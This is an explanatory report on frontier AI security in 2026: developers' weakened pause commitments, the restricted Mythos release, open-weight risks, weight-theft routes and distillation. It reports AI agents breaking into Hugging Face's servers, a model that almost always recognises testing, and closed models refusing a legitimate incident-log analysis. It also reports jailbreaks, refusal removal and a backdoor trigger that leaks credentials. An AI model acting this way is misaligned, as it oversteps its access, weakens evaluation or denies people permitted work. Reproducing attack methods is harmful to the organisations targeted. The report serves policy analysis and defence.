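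### Weaker promises to pause

The strength of a safety framework depends on what the developer will do when the safeguards are not ready. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line. The institute's summary quotes the index's reviewers as saying this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the best overall grade, a C+.

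Anthropic's policy change is the best documented. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. It removed that commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the policy's most significant update yet. According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

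The new policy's fuller argument is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if a careful one stops while others carry on, the least careful determine the pace of development. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

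The argument is reasonable, especially if rivals really are close behind, but every rival can make it too. Stelling and colleagues warned that when developers measure their risk against competitors, standards could fall across the whole industry without any company feeling responsible. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI had already allowed itself similar flexibility in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

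Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions. If it has a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. The promises may seldom apply when there are many competitors and they keep their work secret.

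Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the change as Anthropic giving up on hard commitments, though he prefers that it retreat openly than break a promise and have this discovered later. A company can pause without having promised to, and Anthropic says it remains free to do so. OpenAI did pause in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delays to its research. This is decent evidence that a developer will slow down after an alarming incident, but we learn less from it about what the same company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

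### The restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Because the model was so good at finding software flaws, the company gave access to organisations that could fix them, through a programme named Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The company committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*.

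The programme produced repairs quickly. Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws still unknown to a program's makers. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, within about two weeks, Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla's number is more informative because users remain exposed to a flaw until it is patched.

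On the day of the announcement, a few members of a private Discord group reportedly began using Mythos without permission. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used a contractor's credentials to enter through an outside vendor's systems. They guessed the model's web address from what they knew of Anthropic's past practices, some of which had been revealed by an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training company.

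Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, after members of the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration. They had been using the model for two weeks by then, and the headline of *Claude Mythos Accessed By Discord Group For 2 Weeks Before Anthropic Noticed* suggests that someone other than Anthropic discovered them. They had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating. A spokesperson told reporters that the breach had stayed within the vendor's environment and had not affected Anthropic's own systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not yet confirmed exactly how the group got in, whether the company had cut off their access, or whether they had used the model's hacking abilities.

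The reports describe people sending requests to a model on someone else's servers, though Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline calls this a leak. None of the reports describes anyone copying the weights, so Anthropic could still block the intruders' access and check its records for what they had asked. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. That is a guess, though a state intelligence service certainly has more skill and patience than a chat group.

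On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of comparable ability, to the public. Its classifiers redirected most requests about biology and chemistry, and anything they flagged as hacking or distillation, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough against well-resourced groups. It also began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days so staff could spot attacks spread over many requests.

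Anthropic thought these safeguards were strong enough for general use, even though UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Under Anthropic's policy the chief executive's sign-off is final, but the US government overrode it three days after the launch by ordering the company to cut off foreign users. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic said it had only 90 minutes to comply.

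### What trusted access buys, and what it costs

Project Glasswing has since become a model for trusted-access programmes, in which a developer vets users and then lifts some safeguards for them. Anthropic separates the permissions by field, which limits the harm any one untrustworthy partner can do. Its security partners use Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, while the biology programme it announced in June offers researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones in place. OpenAI similarly gives vetted researchers, companies and government partners fuller use of its cyber models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

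Restricting access mainly gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. That time is short, however. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios. Publishing a patch may therefore put users who are slow to install it in more danger than before, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. Nine weeks is long enough to fix a browser that updates itself, but probably not old hospital equipment.

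The developer also decides whose software gets repaired first. Anthropic's launch partners were mostly very large American companies. Many of their repairs help everybody, since small firms use the same browsers and operating systems as banks. But a small firm's own website gets no such help, and Lindner expects smaller companies to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks. Early use of the best model also presumably gives launch partners such as the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks a commercial advantage over competitors who lack it. Sam Altman of rival developer OpenAI dismissed Anthropic's promotion of Mythos as "fear-based marketing".

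Each new partner also increases the risk of unauthorised use. Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, and thought that some unauthorised use was inevitable. A rough calculation supports him. If 2,000 people have access and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of allowing unauthorised use, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. With 200 people, it is about 18%. A developer can lower the odds by tying access to particular devices, giving contractors less access and monitoring for unusual use, but it can't expect to prevent all unauthorised use if it adds hundreds of partners.

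Limiting access to a small group also hampers the defenders left out, who must work with a model that often refuses their requests. Axios reported in June that Anthropic had no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users. If rival models catch up in the meantime, including ones with weaker safeguards, attackers may get the same capabilities before most defenders do.

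## What changes when the weights are published for anyone to download?

Some of those rival models are open-weight, and nobody vets the people who use them. Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can retrain the model and run it without filters or monitoring, just as an intruder who stole the weights could.

### Removing the refusals

Published weights still contain the model's trained refusals, but further training can remove them. OpenAI did this to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before publishing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. The company found that this can be done without damaging the model's general abilities.

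OpenAI has much better tools than most attackers, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which a few harmful examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it adapts the model to its own work using harmless data.

Most people who want an unrestricted model can download one that others have already made. These are often called "abliterated" models (from "ablation" and "obliteration"). CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for that term, though many are presumably versions of the same few originals. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that tests of terrorist misuse found almost no guardrails left on abliterated models.

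Some attackers don't have to alter the weights. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, jailbroke Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 and got it to produce bomb-making instructions. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and received no reply.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the guardrails on closed models can be removed too, citing an experiment in which researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning access that its developer sold. Hosted fine-tuning is indeed a weak point, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem. But a developer that hosts the altered model can still filter its answers or delete it.

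People who download a published model may also get a copy that someone has tampered with. The security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight models. A certain trigger caused the model to reveal the user's project credentials, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a file's cryptographic signature before they test the model's behaviour, because tests are unlikely to include the trigger.

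### What Anthropic could see and stop

The biology cases that Anthropic made public in September 2026 illustrate what a developer loses when it publishes weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons but could also lead to vaccines or medicines. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant any harm.

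In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that affected how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries the company does not serve. In May the company banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and warned other AI developers and the authorities. If the applicants had used an open-weight model instead, its developer would probably never have learned of the project.

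But the platform's operator was back within days. It changed the software so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models, and the research continued, with Claude still helping to edit the results. The ban gave Anthropic useful information and took the operator some time and effort to get around.

Filters made more difference in a case involving bird flu. They blocked high-risk work with Anthropic's better models, so the researcher spent weeks using two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. In two cases involving toxins, the filters let nearly everything through, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and the users were experts working on new compounds.

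A closed model's safeguards can push a determined expert towards weaker sources of help. The benefit depends on how good the alternatives are, and these include the best open-weight models.

### Testing the worst version

Before publishing a model, a developer can train a copy for harm to find out how dangerous others could make it. Wallace and colleagues called this malicious fine-tuning in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, which is still the best-documented example. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser and hacking puzzles using a computer terminal.

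According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to OpenAI's High level of danger in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It also wanted to know whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

The altered model scored lower than the closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it was one point ahead. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. In outside tests by SecureBio, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than an open-weight model from DeepSeek that also had a browser. The altered model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached the High level, and the company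 published the weights.

OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so it underestimated them and made gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. That mistake at least erred on the side of caution. A more serious limitation is that the study measured what 2025 training methods could get out of the model. People who downloaded the weights still have them and can apply better methods as these appear.

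Tse and colleagues warn that comparing each new model with the latest open-weight ones also lets the baseline shift, so small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

In a survey published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model besides OpenAI's whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 went through government testing in July, before its weights came out. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi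 K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at cyber tasks. But in 41 tasks it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, tested with their outer safeguards off, ran such code in 20 tasks on average.

These results are closer to a minimum than a maximum of what Kimi K3 can do. NIST mentions no version of the model trained specifically for attacks, and the testers looked only at cybersecurity and could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. Anzen Research, which audited the model independently, notes that nobody had published an audit of its intent by the time the weights came out. Anzen also found that Kimi K3 almost always recognised when it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

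The Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 more slowly in August. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote Tse and colleagues' framework, which treats worst-case fine-tuning as necessary before publishing weights. The framework's description of the GLM-5.3 release does not mention whether the evaluations included this fine-tuning.

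Tse and colleagues recommend sorting models into three zones. A developer can publish a model in the green zone, where even a maliciously altered version would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, the developer should open access in stages or only to approved users, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. They also want open-weight models to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones, because open-weight models have no outer safeguards to reduce the risk. This seems right, but if a model turns out to belong in the red zone after publication, the framework's only remedy is for society to prepare for the consequences.

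### Safeguards that stay in the file

Researchers have tried to make the weights hard to misuse, and the most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, since a model cannot reveal what it never learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers filtered out text about biological hazards. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models that had only received safety training after their initial training. Casper and colleagues add that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

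OpenAI had less success when it filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. The two results are compatible because a model can still learn a lot of biology from half the data.

Filtering training data seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field. Casper and colleagues found it less effective for narrow topics and for general habits such as refusing harmful requests. It is also hard to apply to cybersecurity, where finding and fixing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it.

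A model can use a text about a subject even if that subject was left out of its training data. In one experiment, a model trained on filtered data could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a text that contained the answers. Such a model may be worse at finding the right text by itself than a model trained on the subject, just as human novices are worse at this than experts, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

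Other researchers start with a finished model and try to make it forget dangerous knowledge, or to make its safeguards withstand further training. Inventors of these methods often report that the methods withstand thousands of harmful examples or more. When other teams attack them, even the best methods last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten unrelated examples were enough to restore knowledge a model had supposedly forgotten. The methods that last longer tend to make the model worse at other tasks.

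Several hundred training steps are not much of an obstacle, since Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable training data may be harder to get, but nobody yet knows how much this would slow an attacker down. For now, developers should assume that a capable attacker can remove any safeguard they add after the main training.

A newer idea is to train a model so that its dangerous knowledge collects in a separate module. The developer could then publish the model without that module and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories. Researchers have so far shown the technique only on a small scale.

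### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and the Trump administration considered action against Chinese open-weight developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, a group of companies published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. PPC Land counted 77 organisations behind it, and more than 200 eventually signed. The signatories included NVIDIA, which sells the chips many of these models run on, and Google and OpenAI, whose best models are closed.

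Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and altered copies are hard to trace. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also think that many outside researchers will find flaws that a single company would miss, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They add that customers with their own copy of a model are not tied to one supplier.

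*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends open-weight models as one hedge for countries that have no leading AI developer of their own and could lose access to foreign models within days. Anthropic's sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 in June supports this concern about losing access.

The best example of the defenders' argument comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's models broke into its servers in July, its staff wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, but some refused, including Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that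 would usually take days. The analysis sent none of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

CAISI had listed GLM-5.2's willingness to help with cyberattacks as a safety concern. *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* (Afonin, 2026) points out that the same permissiveness made the model useful to the investigators. Hugging Face, whose business is built on sharing open models, said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A trusted-access programme could also have solved the problem, but only if the company had joined before the attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, which is good advice whatever one thinks of open weights.

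Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a reply on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open weights and described models without dangerous abilities as a public good. He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because criminals rarely operate as legitimate American businesses. He wrote that such a restriction would protect companies like his from competition, but that this had never been his aim.

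Amodei disagreed with the letter about who benefits when a powerful model is available to everyone. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and acknowledged that this would work only if China took part.

The two sides are closer than the publicity made them seem, since neither wants a ban and both support testing. Each may well be right about a different field. Giving defenders a strong model can do a lot of good in software, where a company can sometimes patch a flaw within days of finding it, but nobody can fix a weakness in the human immune system that fast.

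They differ more on when to act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants the evidence before release. Amodei has the better argument for open-weight models, because once harm has been demonstrated it is too late to do anything about the copies people have downloaded. Waiting can work for a closed model, which the developer can withdraw.

### Are closed weights still worth guarding?

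If open-weight models are only a little behind closed ones, a developer might wonder why it should spend heavily on protecting a closed model. Zhang cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the gap is six months to a year. The gap may be shorter for some abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, was comparable in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

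The best argument against expensive security is that it provides only a few months' delay. A criminal who cannot steal today's best closed model can wait for an equally good open one, or use a weaker abliterated model now. Guarding the weights also does not stop distillation, which Amodei says can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. On this view, the money would do more good if spent on repairing software and preparing for pandemics, which would help against every model.

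The best reply is that those months are valuable. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox during Mythos's restricted release would have been far less useful if attackers had had the model at the same time. In July, UK AISI wrote that defenders had a "short window to prepare" before today's best cyber abilities might become available without the same safeguards (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The average gap can also hide large differences. For example, Kimi K3 scored zero out of 41 on the most serious kind of exploit.

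A theft could also close the gap between the best closed and open-weight models. If a thief posted the best closed model's weights online, anyone could download them immediately. A thief who kept the weights secret could use them to catch up with the model's developer, which is a particular concern if the thief is a rival state.

The theft of a closed model matters more when the model is new. If open models are nine months behind closed ones, someone who steals a closed model in its first week gains almost nine months on the public, while someone who steals it eight months later gains about one. Developers should therefore protect their newest models most strongly, including those they have not yet released. An older model may still need strong protection if it has a dangerous ability that open-weight developers have kept out of their own models.

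## Who might steal model weights, and by what routes?

How much protection a new model needs depends on who might try to steal it. Measures that stop a hobbyist will hardly slow a foreign intelligence service. For its 2024 study of weight security, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and national security officials. It sorted possible attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them.

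| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional skill, for several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | $1 million | Large attack infrastructure or, for an insider, a job at the company | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
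| 4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | $10 million | State help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | $1 billion | Access that a state has built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

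The classes describe operations, so the same attacker can fall into more than one class. An intelligence agency might put a thousand people on its most important target and two on a minor one. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, are numbered to match the five classes.

An angry employee has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal gang, but RAND put insiders in class 3 because they already have access and defending against them takes a similar investment to defending against a gang. Class 3 includes terrorist organisations only if they are well-resourced. A small terrorist cell without skilled hackers presumably belongs in class 1 or 2, and its best hope of getting a leading model's weights would be to get a copy from whoever stole them.

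The definitions name no countries, so which class a state belongs in has to be inferred. China almost certainly belongs in class 5 for the targets it cares about most, since the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that it had more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea reportedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. This would pay for many class 4 operations, but one class 5 operation could cost more than the whole annual budget, so class 4 is the safer guess. Chinese and French AI developers presumably take the United States into account too, since its spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state and warns that a company will find it much harder to keep out a government that uses its power within its own borders.

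The budgets date from 2024, and AI has since made hacking cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had Claude do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and people had to check Claude's results because it made some up. But each attempt now costs very little. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that one full AI attempt at a simulated attack on a company network costs about £65.

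### Thirty-eight routes

RAND lists 38 routes, in nine categories, that could help a thief reach the weights. It found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. For each route, its experts estimated how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed. The last column below gives the weakest class with at least a 40% chance of success by at least one route in that category.

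| Category (number of routes) | What the attacker does | Weakest class with at least a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Uses a software flaw to run a program on the company's machines | 1 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Gets hold of a real user's login, or widens what a login allows | 1 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Attacks the software that builds and runs models, or reconstructs a model from its answers | 2 |
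| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finds a copy of the data, or a way in, that the main defences do not cover | 3 |
| Physical access (7) | Reaches the equipment in person, by stealth or by force | 3 |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Gets in through a supplier or through other people's software and equipment | 3 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Recruits, pressures or plants people who have access | 3 |
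| Undermining access control (4) | Breaks the system that checks who may enter | 4 |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Reaches machines that are cut off from the internet, or eavesdrops on equipment and communications | 4 |

A class 1 attacker has at least a 40% chance of succeeding by three of the 38 routes: exploiting known flaws that the company has not patched, tricking employees, and using exposed passwords. The number rises to five routes for class 2, 19 for class 3, 29 for class 4 and 36 for class 5. The biggest jump is from class 2, a lone hacker, to class 3, a professional gang or an employee. Even class 5 attackers, the most capable states, have less than a 40% chance by the other two routes, which are hiding weaknesses in security products and sending in the army.

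These figures overstate the danger in one way, because an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, and a real theft usually takes several such steps. If it takes four, each with a 70% chance of success, the whole operation has a 24% chance. The experts were also considering an average technology company with basic security, and the leading AI developers are presumably better defended.

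But an attacker can try again. Ten independent operations with a 24% chance each would succeed at least once about 94% of the time, and RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year. Repeated attempts on one company are less promising, since it may notice the first and tighten its defences. States also reuse their tools, so an agency that spends $500,000 finding a software flaw doesn't have to spend that again to use it on the next target.

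The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about spies, physical break-ins and what the most capable states can do, so the scores for classes 4 and 5 are the least certain. But they broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk that deserves a lot of effort.

### Who could use a stolen model?

A thief also has to be able to run the model. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte. A server with eight accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) of 192 gigabytes each has about 1.5 terabytes of memory, which leaves about a third free for the text the model is processing. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but people can rent one by the hour. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would nearly fill two such servers.

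One server is enough for a small number of users. At RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs, a million words of answers would cost about $7. A thief with few users would run the hardware less efficiently than a commercial service and pay more per word, but the bill would still be small next to the $1 million budget of a class 3 operation.

LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, describes criminal and state-linked groups that break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the companies' expense. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said one such case involved Chinese cyber spies.

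For a terrorist group, the main obstacle is getting the weights. Hardware would do little to stop a group that had them, because one rented or hijacked server can run a model for a few people. The group would still need someone able to set it up, and the model's advice would not supply materials or laboratory skills.

A state can do far more with the same file. If one server can handle 50 users or AI agents at a time, serving 100,000 at once takes 2,000 servers, or 16,000 accelerators. A large state could find that many and run thousands of copies for hacking, intelligence analysis or AI research. It could also retrain the model for its own purposes and study it to improve its own models.

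Gekker and colleagues warn that a rival state that stole weights could wipe out potentially years of technological advantage and make the race between countries more dangerous. "Years" seems too high for China if its best open-weight models are only months behind, and the victim's next model would reopen the gap. For a state with no strong models of its own, "years" could easily be right.

### The record so far

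The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, and that still seems to be true in December 2026. The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA was a different kind of failure, because Meta had chosen to share that model with researchers. But Google's threat analysts reported in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting companies' AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

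Several break-ins in 2026 reached AI companies' private code. In May, a criminal group named TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 of the French developer Mistral's code repositories for around $25,000, and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported that the 5 gigabytes included code for training, fine-tuning and delivering models. Mistral confirmed that attackers had contaminated some of its published software, but said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. In September, Amir (2026) reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that code then on sale looked a lot like the material from May.

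TeamPCP planted malicious code in open-source packages that many companies use, and the campaign infected two OpenAI employees' devices. The intruders reached some of OpenAI's internal code repositories and took a limited number of credentials, but OpenAI found no sign that they had taken anything else, according to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026). In March, OpenAI's process for signing its Mac apps had downloaded another open-source package that a North Korean group had tampered with. Neither group had to attack OpenAI directly, which fits RAND's estimate that a class 3 attacker has a 60 to 80% chance of making progress through other people's software.

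A few well-intentioned researchers at Hacktron, a security firm, got further. On 23 July they found a flaw in the software that runs OpenAI's public discussion forum. They used a version of Claude Opus 4.8 meant for vetted security professionals to write code that would exploit the flaw, but at first it didn't work. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had found a way to exploit the flaw. From the forum the researchers got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account, which let them read files in one of the company's main code repositories.

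Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* reports, citing people familiar with the repository, that it holds OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but probably not its weights. The researchers stopped once they saw they could reach sensitive data, and told OpenAI, which has since fixed the problem. OpenAI said its own review found only limited reading of private material.

Judging by the people and time involved, this looks like a class 1 or 2 operation. RAND gave a class 2 attacker only a 20 to 40% chance of finding and using an unknown flaw. One success doesn't prove that estimate wrong, especially as hackers seldom announce their failures. But an attack that failed one afternoon worked the next day, apparently because a better model had come out. The operation is also some evidence against Woodward and Rogoyski's view that AI only helps attackers exploit familiar weaknesses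 such as unpatched software and default passwords.

The lack of a known theft of model weights is weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most such intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them.

The lack of any publicly known theft of a leading model's weights is decent evidence that no gang has stolen them and tried to sell them, but it is very weak evidence about theft by states. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen such weights, and that the theft would have had a 10% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower the estimate only to about 28%. Criminals who want money usually have to advertise, as TeamPCP did. If a criminal theft had an 80% chance of becoming public, the same silence would lower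 a 30% estimate to about 8%.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival might also have chosen not to steal the weights because it could get much of their value more cheaply by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. Any customer can get those answers, and if the stronger model shows its reasoning, the rival can train on that too.

RAND counted distillation among its 38 routes in 2024. It gave even class 5 attackers only a 40 to 60% chance of succeeding this way, but warned that this could change quickly. By September 2026 the US government was describing distillation as the core of the development strategy of six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*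 (2026), they have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

The agencies describe a grey market of intermediaries, known as transfer stations, that hide where requests come from and get around American companies' geographic restrictions. Anthropic separately accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough to look like ordinary heavy use.

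China rejected the distillation accusations. Its embassy in Washington called them a deliberate attack on the development of China's AI industry, CNN reported, and foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to self-reliance and strength in science. American companies have distilled each other's models too. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

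Parts of the advisory call for caution. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out later. It also says that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Kimi K3's launch on 16 July, because Anthropic had to withdraw it for most of June. That is enough time to collect many answers for the last stage of training, but probably too little for Fable 5 to account for most of Kimi K3's abilities.

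Distillation also copies only the abilities that the answers reveal. Fable 5's classifiers sent requests about hacking to an older model, so Moonshot would have learned little about Fable 5's best hacking abilities, which stolen weights would have included. This may partly explain why Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in government tests.

The three agencies advise American developers to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could make the copies worse, but honest customers mistaken for distillers would also get wrong or poorer answers. A developer that sells access to a model can probably make distillation slower and more expensive, but not stop it.

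### Stealing the know-how

A competitor can also steal the methods developers use to improve models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to these methods, which include new model designs, training techniques and ways of running models more cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved about every eight months the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. A stolen technique that halved a rival's computing needs would therefore be worth about eight months of the field's average progress.

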